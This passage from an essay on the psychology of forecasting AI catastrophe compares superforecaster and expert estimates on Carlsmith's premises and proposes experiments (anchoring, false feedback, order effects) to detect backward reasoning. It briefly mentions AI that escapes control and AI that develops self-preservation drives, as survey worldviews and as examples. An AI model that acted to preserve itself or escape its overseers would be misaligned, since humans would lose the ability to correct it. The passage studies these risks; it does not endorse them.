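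The most informative question for skeptics was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds about AI risk. For the concerned group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether highly respected alignment researchers would change theirs. The concerned group's median estimate would be 6% if those researchers did and 32% if they didn't. These participants predicted they would respond to their colleagues much as Bruno did. Rosenberg and colleagues think they would more likely do so because trusted colleagues had learned something than because of social pressure. If so, participants could rationally change their overall estimates first and revise their premises afterward.

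### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Good Judgment gave superforecasters nearly the same questionnaire that Carlsmith's earlier reviewers had received. The superforecasters first answered it alone, then discussed their answers on a shared platform, and made final forecasts in May 2023. The table compares Carlsmith's original probabilities with the medians of those forecasts.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
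|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful systems become possible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the others. People who were optimistic in general would probably have given lower figures throughout. People working backward from a low overall estimate might well have accepted the early premises and lowered their figures for the later ones, which are harder to assess. But we would expect the same answers from someone who thinks that AI will be hard to align and that people will correct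 its failures in time. The sixth premise is partly a question of values, so a lower figure there isn't necessarily a more optimistic forecast.

It may look as though the superforecasters trusted a direct estimate of 1% over premises that implied 0.2%. But a gap like this can appear even if every person's overall estimate equals the product of that person's premises. Consider three forecasters and two premises:

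| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

All three forecasters multiplied correctly, and the median of their products is 9%. Multiplying the median for each premise gives only 1%, because both medians are low even though only C doubts both premises. With a different mix of forecasters, the product of the medians could be higher than the median of the products.

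If the forecasters ranked in the same order on every premise, the same person would supply every median and the gap would disappear. A gap that comes only from aggregation therefore means people differ over which premises are weak. They may have different views, or some may be offsetting one premise with another to preserve a total, as Bruno does. The superforecaster medians don't distinguish between these explanations, or show whether aggregation caused the whole gap.

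Individual answers to Good Judgment's extra question, about whether a person's product was above, below or equal to their direct estimate, would be much more useful. The question covered only futures in which all six premises are true, so other routes to catastrophe couldn't explain a difference. A direct estimate below the product would fit the skeptics' distrust of long arguments, while one above it would fit a worry about the multiple-stage fallacy. As in Kokotajlo's case, a gap in either direction would suggest that the person had not fully adjusted the premises to fit the direct estimate.

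Carlsmith published a spreadsheet of each superforecaster's probabilities, with links to the available reviews. A researcher could use it to compare the figures and comments person by person. It mostly contains forecasts made before the group discussion, so it isn't a breakdown of the May 2023 medians.

In separate questions, superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, by 2070. They gave a 6% chance that, if AGI arrived by then, it would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, higher than the 1% they gave for Carlsmith's chain. The shorter argument may have reduced the effect of the multiple-stage fallacy, but it also had a deadline 130 years later and defined AI differently.

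Carlsmith's response to the project also involved some backward inference. He said that the superforecasters' written arguments hadn't moved him much, but their low estimates had made him somewhat more skeptical of his own view. He had reason to treat the estimates as evidence, though he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such long-term questions. A researcher who recorded only his response to the arguments would have missed part of the reason for this shift.

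### Unexpected AI progress as a natural test

Another way to look for forward inference is to check whether forecasters' estimates respond to fast AI progress. If someone's estimate of catastrophe depends on when powerful AI will arrive, news that AI is advancing faster than she expected should usually raise that estimate. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI then did much better than most of them expected, according to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

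| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In 2022, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among experts. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a related question in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The survey, covered in the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, included the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. Robins's newer superforecaster median, 0.88% by 2050,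 is for a catastrophe of about the same size.

The two superforecaster medians have different deadlines. If the 2.13% risk were spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, about 0.66% would fall between 2026 and 2050. The newer figure is about a third higher than that. This comparison is rough, because forecasters may not spread the risk evenly and the two surveys didn't question the same group of people. The actual increase could easily be larger, or there could be none. Still, the comparison gives little sign that superforecasters' estimates rose severalfold.

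A small increase would not show that their estimates are disconnected from their premises. The skeptics of 2023, most of them superforecasters, already gave a 90% chance to powerful AI by 2100. Raising that to 100% and leaving the other premises unchanged would increase the implied estimate by only about a ninth, from 2.13% to 2.37% if applied to the 2022 figure. Earlier arrival might also leave less time to solve alignment, so someone reasoning forward from the premises could raise the estimate further. A catastrophe estimate for 2050 would be a better test than one for 2100, because faster progress changes the chance of powerful AI by 2050 more than the chance by 2100.

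The skeptics had also said in advance how they would respond to one kind of progress. Their median probability of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematics problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't. A conditional forecast like this is a commitment that others can check later. A skeptic who gave those figures and then barely reacted to AI's success in mathematics would be consistent rather than evasive.

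The Institute found almost no relationship between how accurate people were on the questions that had resolved and how worried they were about long-term risks. This doesn't tell us much about whether people reasoned backward from their estimates either. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, while others covered topics such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Someone could also be accurate about next year's AI systems and badly wrong about alignment.

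A more direct test would compare individual forecasters. Someone who had given the olympiad result a 1% chance was more surprised by it than someone who had given it 40%. If people reason forward from the speed of AI progress, the more surprised forecasters should raise their catastrophe estimates more, unless they had already thought timing unimportant. The Institute could test this by questioning the 2022 participants again. It would also need to ask about their other premises, since governments and safety research had changed too.

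LEAP could provide this kind of data. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute collected new timelines and repeated a 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Comparing the change in each panelist's timeline with the change in their answer about society would be more informative than comparing group medians, which can stay the same while many individuals change their minds.

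A question about mathematics could serve the same purpose. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters whether AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous math problems. According to Bazir, experts gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. As AI improves at mathematics, the Institute could check whether panelists who gave low probabilities raise their catastrophe estimates more than the others do.

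### Beliefs that occur together

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed a larger group of 111 AI experts, mostly academics, after emailing 1,090 people. Those who thought the risk of catastrophe was overstated also tended to think that future AI would be a tool without goals that people could always turn off. Those who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to be more concerned. Field describes these as two worldviews, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

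These clusters come from a single survey, so they can't show which belief came first. Experts could also have good reasons to hold the beliefs together, since a tool that people can always turn off would be less dangerous.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity with safety research may explain some of the skepticism. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But concern may also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

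Experts' beliefs about risk also varied with whether they wanted AGI. On a five-point scale, agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI averaged 3.4 among experts who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. The first group may have downplayed the danger because they wanted AGI, but they could also have wanted it because they thought it was safe.

The podcast analysis by Koçak and colleagues has a similar limit. Across optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, forecasts and claims about causes made up about two-thirds of the basic disagreements but only about two-fifths of the premises. Disagreements about facts were much rarer than expected from the number of factual premises. People who adjust premises to fit a conclusion could produce this pattern, because a forecast is easier to change than a checkable fact. But experts who reason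 forward from the same facts could also produce it, if they disagree mainly about the future.

The method also makes speakers' reasoning look more orderly than it may have been. For 76% of the conclusions, the language models added at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated, on the assumption that the speaker was trying to be coherent. The added premises are therefore partly inferred from the conclusions. The resulting chain may describe the argument well, but it can't show that the speaker held the missing premise before reaching the conclusion.

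The podcast archive might still help researchers study the direction of guests' reasoning, because it covers 2018 to March 2026 and some guests appeared more than once. A guest who repeatedly replaced failed premises without changing the conclusion would look more like Bruno than Farah. Researchers would have to use only the premises that guests stated and account for differences in the host's questions.

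### A short reading and an hour-long event

Field also randomly assigned each expert one of four short readings. Three warned about AI or technological risk, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't discuss existential risk. Agreement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks rose slightly afterward, but the data were too weak to establish an effect, and responses were similar across the four readings. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The readings also took less than five minutes, which might not be enough to change any premise that mattered to an expert.

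A longer event at Harvard University in March 2026 produced a clearer change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people who came to hear Nate Soares argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin and the audience for about 48 more. Among the 89 people whom the researchers could match across both surveys, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

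| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The expert result depends on just two people, so it isn't good evidence that the event made experts less worried.

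Newcomers changed their estimates more, as one would expect if their initial estimates were tentative. Attendees who already knew the subject may have changed less because they had already considered the arguments, or because they were more committed to a number. The researchers asked about familiarity only after the event, which may have affected how people remembered their earlier knowledge.

The survey had no comparison group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously. It also used seven ranges instead of exact probabilities, so a change from 45% to 55% would not show up, while a small change across a boundary could count as 20 points.

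Kestin and Soares interpret a link between changes in people's estimates and increases in their confidence as further evidence that these people had updated their beliefs. But the Quest students also became confident as they settled on a verdict and changed how they rated the arguments. Greater confidence could therefore accompany reasoning from premises to an estimate or from an estimate back to its premises.

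The survey question included an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. If attendees followed it, new beliefs about whether governments would intervene shouldn't explain much of the rise. The event may have persuaded them that alignment was harder or that powerful AI would arrive sooner. Or it may have made catastrophe seem more likely first, and they then judged those premises differently. Kestin and Soares did not ask about the premises before and after the event, so readers can't tell from their data which of these happened.

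## Shifting the conclusion and measuring the premises

An experimenter could answer the question that the Harvard survey left open by changing people's estimates alone and then measuring their premises.

Suppose several hundred people answer Carlsmith's six questions and also directly estimate the probability of catastrophe, and their typical answers match Carlsmith's. A week later, an experimenter picks half of them at random and raises their direct estimates from 5.1% to 7.7% without telling them anything about AI. Everyone then answers the six questions again.

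Only backward inference predicts that the premises will follow the estimate, provided the experimenter hasn't also changed people's general outlook. To support 7.7%, the product of the six probabilities has to grow by half, and raising the third premise from 40% to 60% would be enough. One way to measure the result is:

premise response = ln(new product / old product) / ln(new estimate / old estimate)

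The response is 1 if the premises change enough to match the new estimate and 0 if they don't change. If the estimate rises to 7.7% and the product only to 6.3%, the response is about one half. The formula gives erratic values for a person whose estimate barely moved, so the experimenter should calculate the response from each group's average changes in logarithms, after subtracting any change in the untouched half.

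The experiment works only if the push changes people's estimates. Farah may keep hers at 5%, because the premises it rests on haven't changed. If nearly everyone keeps their original estimate, the experimenter learns nothing from finding that their premises didn't change either.

### Why an expert's estimate is a poor push

An experiment could shift someone's estimate by showing her an expert's. An expert's estimate is evidence, so Farah could reasonably respond by raising the probability she gives to some of the premises. Bruno might make the same changes because he dislikes disagreeing with important people. The experiment would detect backward inference in both, but it couldn't show that only Bruno was rationalizing.

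Tappin and colleagues avoided this problem by using signals of known accuracy. But nobody knows how often experts are right about human extinction, so a participant could defend almost any response by saying she trusts the experts a lot or hardly at all.

An experimenter could avoid this by first showing every participant the full list of overall estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers. The experimenter would then draw one reviewer at random, in front of the participant, and leave that reviewer's figure on the screen. The participant has already seen the figure, so the draw gives her no new information, but having the figure in view may still affect her own estimate.

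### Openly random numbers

The number could be drawn at random instead of coming from an expert. People's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just considered, even one they know is random. Psychologists call this anchoring. A participant could draw a ticket marked either 1% or 40%, say whether she thinks a catastrophe is more or less likely than that, and then give her own estimate. Because she drew the ticket herself, she would have no reason to treat the number as evidence.

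Participants also give the premises as percentages, so someone with 40 in mind may write larger numbers for everything than someone with 1 in mind, without inferring anything from her estimate. To check for this, the experimenter could reverse the third question for half the participants, asking how likely it is that safe systems will *not* be much harder to build. A general pull toward larger numbers would raise the answers to both versions, whereas backward inference from a higher risk would raise answers to the original question and lower answers to the reversed one.

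An anchor might also change the number people write without changing what they believe. Bruno could write 9% because 40 is on his mind and still feel that 5% is about right. He would then have no reason to adjust his premises, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that he doesn't reason backward. Asking for the estimate again as a choice between bets would help show whether his belief had moved.

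### False feedback about an earlier answer

A more forceful method is to convince people that they have already given a different answer. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to reverse some of the answers on a paper survey of moral opinions. When participants went back over the survey, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of their original answers. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

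In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether the effect lasts. Their analysis included 140 students at Lund University in Sweden. Each student marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as a proposal to return control of schools from local to national government. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The software had moved two of these to the other side of the scale, so that someone who had disagreed now appeared to agree. Half the students only had to read out each answer, and the other half also had to explain it.

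Students corrected about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues again a few minutes later and after about a week, their attitudes had shifted toward the false answers both times. The shift was considerably larger among those who had explained themselves. Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people.

This is good evidence that a planted conclusion can last a week, but the researchers measured only the attitudes they had altered, not the beliefs that support them. To adapt the method to AI, an experimenter could show someone who wrote 5% an altered response of 9%. The experimenter would ask some participants only to confirm the figure and others to explain it, then ask everyone about the six premises. If the premises shifted only among those who explained the figure, backward inference might depend on being asked for reasons,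 which soon happens to anyone who publishes a P(doom).

False feedback can give a participant a little information. If she sees 9% as her answer, she has some reason to think that she considered the question and found catastrophe fairly likely. *Depolarizing American voters*, a later choice-blindness study, suggests that people do treat their survey answers as behavior they have to interpret. She learns little from the feedback if she answered only five minutes ago, because her evidence hasn't changed. But after so short a time, she may also remember what she wrote. AI forecasters may be especially hard to fool, because people with better analytical skills corrected more of the altered answers in the second Lund experiment.

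### Unwelcome policies and financial stakes

An experimenter can change how much people want the estimate to be high or low, instead of changing the estimate directly. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay did this for climate change by varying the policy that seemed to follow from it. According to IFLScience, 22% of Republicans agreed that the world would warm as much as climate scientists expect when the proposed solution involved taxes or government regulation, compared with 55% when it was new technology promoted through the free market. Campbell and Kay call this solution aversion. In Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), Campbell says that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

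That is a very large difference, and respondents appear to be reasoning backward, from a conclusion about what the government should do to a premise about the climate. But there is a more innocent explanation for some of it. A Republican who reads a forecast of warming alongside a call for regulation may suspect that the writer has a political agenda, and trust the forecast less. She would then be using the policy as evidence about the source.

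In an AI version, the experimenter could tell participants that governments are likely to respond to a high estimate either by licensing every large AI model or by offering prizes for safety research. The experimenter should choose between these policies by an open random draw, so that the choice can't reveal anyone's agenda. Participants would also need to estimate the risk assuming neither policy is adopted. Otherwise, someone who thinks licensing would work has a good reason to lower their estimate after reading about it.

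Money seems to have a weaker effect on beliefs. In *Motivated political reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2021) asked 1,500 Americans how likely factual statements were to be true, on six topics including migration and animal welfare. One statement was that animals feel less pain than humans. Some participants knew as they answered that they would also decide whether to donate to related charities, so certain beliefs could have made it harder for them to keep the money. Beliefs did not shift in this group, or among participants who knew that somebody else would see their answers before deciding whether to donate.

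Barron and colleagues got a different result when they first asked participants about their values, such as whether it is wrong to eat animals. On average, participants' factual beliefs were almost the same as those of a group that hadn't been asked about values. But people on the left and right had moved in opposite directions, each toward the average belief in their own party. The shift was nearly as large as the original gap between the two sides. An experiment on AI that reported only averages could miss an effect in the same way, because trying to shift people's conclusion might lower the probabilities that already optimistic people give the premises and raise those that already worried people give them. The experimenter should therefore decide in advance to analyze people with high and low initial estimates separately.

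A lottery that gave half the participants a few shares in an AI company would give the winners a reason to want AI to be safe without giving them any evidence that it is. The donation result suggests that the shares might have little effect. But an engineer with most of her savings in the AI company she works for has much more at stake, so finding no effect in the lottery wouldn't rule out that self-interest influences her estimate.

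Experiments about AI have come close to this design. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko gave people information about how technology will affect certain kinds of work, then measured their views on regulation. This information changes people's stake in AI, but it is also relevant to Carlsmith's first premise, because a system must be capable to replace professionals. No published experiment appears to have shifted people's estimates of AI catastrophe without giving them relevant information and then measured how likely they think the premises are.

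### Moral views and feelings

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, argue that people often resolve a moral conflict by changing their beliefs about the facts. Someone who thinks capital punishment is wrong in itself but saves lives faces a difficult choice, which becomes easier if she decides that it doesn't deter anyone. In one study, described in Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, they asked 1,567 website visitors about four issues, including capital punishment and the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists. The more acceptable people found an act in itself, the more good consequences and the fewer bad ones they expected from it.

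This correlation could reflect causation in either direction, so Liu and Ditto also ran an experiment. Participants read an essay arguing that capital punishment is right or wrong in itself, without claims about its effects. Their beliefs about its effects shifted to match the essay's position. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, says this tendency worsens political conflict because groups with different values also end up disagreeing about the facts.

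In the AI version, an essay might argue that it is wrong to create minds more powerful than our own, however safe they are. If readers then thought alignment was harder, they would have no good reason for the change. But the experimenter couldn't be sure that they had reasoned backward from their estimate of catastrophe, because the essay might have made them dislike AI, and the dislike might have affected the estimate and the premises separately. In that case they would resemble Dina, at least temporarily.

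The same ambiguity affects an experiment in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000). About 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology that covered only its risks or only its benefits, and rated both again. After a text about nuclear power's good safety record, its average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Its average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text hadn't discussed benefits.

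Finucane and colleagues explain this by an "affect heuristic," in which people consult their overall feeling about a technology when they judge its risks and benefits, so a text that improves the feeling changes both judgments. This explanation fits an earlier experiment of theirs, which gave some students only about five seconds to make each rating, leaving little time for analysis. Across 23 hazards, the average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 for these students and −0.12 for students with no time limit.

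*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment on the three technologies with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how much people changed their ratings of whatever the text didn't mention.

| What the text described | Rating it left out | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
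| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held up. In the fourth case, reading that a technology has few benefits made people rate its benefits lower but didn't make it seem riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that benefits may stir weaker feelings than risks do, or that people know useless technologies are rarely dangerous, since society would have no reason to tolerate a technology that was both. They also point out that neither experiment shows that feelings cause these effects. Some people may read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", so the two questions may partly measure the same thing.

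These results are mostly a warning for tests of backward inference, because a manipulation that makes AI seem more sinister could shift every answer at once. Questions about other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, would show whether participants had become gloomier in general. Questions about AI that have little to do with catastrophe, such as whether it will translate novels well, would show whether they had turned against AI. If these answers shift as much as the answers about the premises, the experimenter has probably changed participants' broader outlook as well as their conclusion.

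Carlsmith's first premise, that very capable AI is possible, provides another check. Reasoning backward from a higher estimate of catastrophe should make people more confident in this premise, whereas gloom or dislike might well make them less confident, because many people see rapid progress as good news or as company hype.

### Moving one premise instead

An experiment that pushes only the conclusion can't detect forward inference, because Farah and Dina both leave their premises alone. So a second group should receive real evidence about one premise, and the experimenter should check whether their estimates follow. If the evidence raises the third premise from 40% to 60%, the product rises by half:

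0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 7.7%

Farah's direct estimate should rise from 5.1% to 7.7%, while Dina's should stay at about 5%. The evidence has to be narrow enough to affect only one premise, such as a technical account of how training methods fail to make a model behave well in unfamiliar situations. A frightening story about an AI system escaping its developers would affect the reader's mood and their estimates of several premises.

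This kind of change is possible even for controversial beliefs. The online appendix to *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes a study in which 683 people read research reports for or against capital punishment. The reports changed both their beliefs about the policy and their support for it.

In a choice-blindness experiment before a Swedish general election, reported in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) secretly altered people's answers on political issues so that the answers appeared to favor the opposing coalition. Participants detected at most 22% of the changes, and their voting intentions then shifted. However, the researchers also summarized the altered answers in an overall score before asking about voting again, so participants may have responded to the score and not to the individual issues.

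Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, couldn't reproduce the shift in votes during Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In street interviews with 56 people, nobody switched candidates. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The online alterations were weak because the software moved answers only just past the middle of the scale. But participants in the street missed 60% of the alterations they were asked about and still didn't change their votes. Some had strong feelings against the other party, and others said the survey hadn't covered their real political beliefs.

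Those who gave the second explanation accepted new premises but kept their old conclusion by deciding that the premises didn't matter. Someone could likewise accept that alignment is hard but keep their estimate of AI catastrophe by citing a consideration outside Carlsmith's chain, much as Robins did with his three extra factors. The experimenter should therefore ask participants for any reasons outside the six premises before and after showing them the evidence.

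### People who keep the total

Bruno would probably accept 60% for the third premise, then lower his estimate for another until the product is back at 5.1%, which is less visible. Here is how he would compare with the others, and with somebody who goes halfway, if only the third and fifth premises change.

| Person | Third premise | Fifth premise | Product | Direct estimate | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
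| Everyone before the evidence | 40% | 40% | 5.1% | about 5% | |
| Farah | 60% | 40% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 0% |
| Dina | 60% | 40% | 7.7% | about 5% | 0% |
| Halfway case | 60% | 32.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 50% |
| Bruno | 60% | 26.7% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 100% |

An experimenter who asked only about the third premise and the direct estimate could not distinguish Bruno from Dina, so the last column requires all six premises. It is the sum of the changes in the logarithms of the other five premises, divided by the change in the logarithm of the third, with the sign reversed. For Bruno, the logarithm of the fifth premise changes by ln(26.7/40), or −0.405, and that of the third by ln(60/40), or +0.405, so he has offset the whole increase. Adding up the changes matters because people will lower different premises, and the average for any single one may hardly move.

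Bruno gave his estimate for the fifth premise on the assumption that the third is true, so learning that the third is more likely gives him no good reason to lower his estimate for the fifth. He could reply that if alignment is visibly hard, people will see more warning signs and be more careful. This is a fair argument, but the experimenter can ask participants in advance what they would say about the other five premises if they came to think the third was 60% likely. If someone answered "the same as now" and then cut the fifth premise to 27% when the evidence arrived, that change would be hard to defend.

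One round of answers can't identify an individual Bruno, because people's answers vary even without news. Suppose the logarithm of each premise's probability changes between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.2. A change of that size would move a premise from 40% to about 33% or 49%. If the changes are independent, their sum over five premises has a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than Bruno's entire offset of 0.405. Groups are much easier to measure. With 200 people who receive the evidence and 200 who don't, the standard error of the difference is about 0.045, so even an average offset of one quarter would probably be detectable.

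An average offset of one quarter could mean that a quarter of the participants offset everything or that everyone offsets about a quarter. Repeating the experiment on the same people with evidence about different premises would help distinguish these cases, since Bruno should keep his total unchanged every time.

Studying only the people who accepted the evidence could bias the result, because they may differ from people who didn't, for instance by being more willing to change any answer. Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but not the parts of them that responded. The same problem applies to a similar analysis by Finucane and colleagues, who looked at the 331 cases in which a text had changed the rating it was meant to change. The other rating moved as predicted in 45% of those cases and the opposite way in 23%.

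### Participants who guess, and the ethics of deceiving them

Many AI forecasters have read about anchoring and motivated reasoning, so some may guess the study's purpose. A participant who does may keep her premises unchanged to look rational, or change them to be helpful. Efendic and colleagues excluded people who guessed the hypothesis, along with those who failed other checks. Excluding guessers can bias the results if the push on the conclusion makes the purpose easier to guess in one group than in another, so it is safer to report the results both with and without them.

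Asking people whether they noticed anything may also miss some who detected the false feedback. Participants in the online Argentine study were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they didn't ask to change them. Rieznik and colleagues interpret this as unconscious detection. A drop in confidence could therefore be another sign that the false feedback hadn't fully worked.

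False feedback also requires the experimenter to deceive people, and the effects can last. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it, and they ate less egg salad, even four months later. Persuading someone that her estimate of the chance of human extinction is three times as high as it really is could do more harm. She might lose sleep over it or change careers, and if she is a well-known forecaster, other people may rely on the distorted figure.

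Strandberg and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and explained the deception to everyone at the end, telephoning those who missed the second session. But they left participants misinformed for about a week because they wanted to know whether the attitudes lasted. A test of backward inference doesn't need that delay, because the experimenter can measure the premises within minutes, then reveal the trick and show each participant her real answer before she leaves. Deception would still be a bad choice for a panel that surveys the same forecasters every few months, since people who have been tricked once may not trust the next questionnaire. Random tickets and openly drawn policies involve no lies, so they are better for specialists, even if they move estimates less.

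## Varying the order of premises, conclusion and evidence

An experimenter can also look for backward inference by changing the order in which people receive evidence or answer questions. The order shouldn't matter to an ideal Bayesian. Suppose Farah starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. She reads one report that counts 3 to 1 in favor of catastrophe and another that counts 2 to 1 against it. If she reads the alarming report first, her estimate rises to about 14% and then falls to 7%. In the other order, it falls to about 3% and then rises to 7%. Her odds end at 3 to 38 both times because the order in which she multiplies them by the two ratios doesn't change the result.

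The order in which someone receives information should not affect her final estimate, even when one piece of information changes the meaning of another. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) gives an abstract example that could describe a safety test. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the test is equally likely to be perfect or worthless. Someone who hears that the system failed should become 75% confident that it is dangerous. She should then move to 100% if she learns that the test is perfect, or back to 50% if she learns that it is worthless. Someone who learns about the test first should stay at 50% until she hears the result, then reach the same final estimate.

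With order tests, researchers also don't need to know how reliable each person thought the evidence was. If everyone reads the same real arguments in a random order, opinions about how reliable the arguments are should be similar in each group, and so should the average final beliefs.

Order can sometimes be evidence. Schwitzgebel (2015) discusses an example from the philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, in which a smile followed by a frown means something different from a frown followed by a smile. An experimenter can avoid this by telling participants that the order is random.

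### Learning which side to take

Little and Nunnari varied the order of information to test whether party loyalty or arguing biases how people process it. In their endorsement study, 1,500 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, considered six real state ballot measures, such as a 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. For each measure, they saw a short argument for or against it and the names of two politicians from one party who supported it and two from the other who opposed it. Every measure had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could randomize which party seemed to favor it without lying. They also randomized whether the politicians or the argument came first.

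In the arguing study, 1,500 people each considered three measures without party information. The researchers randomly assigned them to argue for or against each measure, with a possible bonus for persuasive writing. Participants learned their side either before or after reading four pieces of information, then wrote their argument.

The table shows how much each influence changed people's final stated likelihood of voting for a measure, in percentage points.

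| What the researchers varied | Effect when learned after the information | Effect when learned before | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the participant's own party or the other party supported the measure | 12.5 | 11.7 | −0.8 |
| Whether the participant had to argue for or against it | 7.1 | 11.8 | +4.7 |

Participants tended to follow their party, but the point at which they learned its position made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.6 to 1.0 points, so any bias from the timing was small. Participants also rated arguments about 10 points higher out of 100 when the arguments agreed with their initial view, but this could be rational, as it could be for Koehler's scientists.

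Learning early which side to argue made a difference of about 2.2 to 7.2 points (confidence interval). Even the 7-point effect among people who learned their side last is hard to justify, since being randomly assigned a side is no evidence about a ballot measure. Some of them may have thought of good new reasons while writing, but they had looked for reasons on only one side.

Little and Nunnari's explanation is that people who know their side are more likely to take in information that helps it. In their model, information a person takes in adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to her log odds, and information she ignores adds nothing. Suppose she starts at 50% and reads one point for a measure and one against, each favoring its side by 2 to 1. If she takes in both, she stays at 50%. If she knows she must argue for the measure and ignores the opposing point half the time, her average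 log odds rise to the equivalent of 59%. Learning her side after reading both points wouldn't have this effect, provided she doesn't reconsider them.

Their memory tests gave this explanation little support. In both studies, participants later had to say whether particular phrases had appeared in what they read. Knowing their party's position early didn't help people remember arguments that agreed with it. Knowing which side to argue improved recall of helpful information relative to unhelpful information by only about 1.7 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

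Two analyses that the researchers hadn't planned in advance were more favorable. While reading the four pieces of information, participants who knew they would argue for a measure moved about 2 points toward it relative to those who knew they would argue against it, which would account for about half of the order effect. Participants were also especially likely to use helpful information in their arguments if they had known it was helpful when they read it.

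Little and Nunnari caution that order can matter for reasons other than motives. People remember the first and last items in a series best, and they recall vague sentences about sorting things into groups more easily if they already know the sentences describe doing laundry. In the arguing study, people who learned their side early may also have shifted toward it twice, once when they learned it and again when they wrote the argument.

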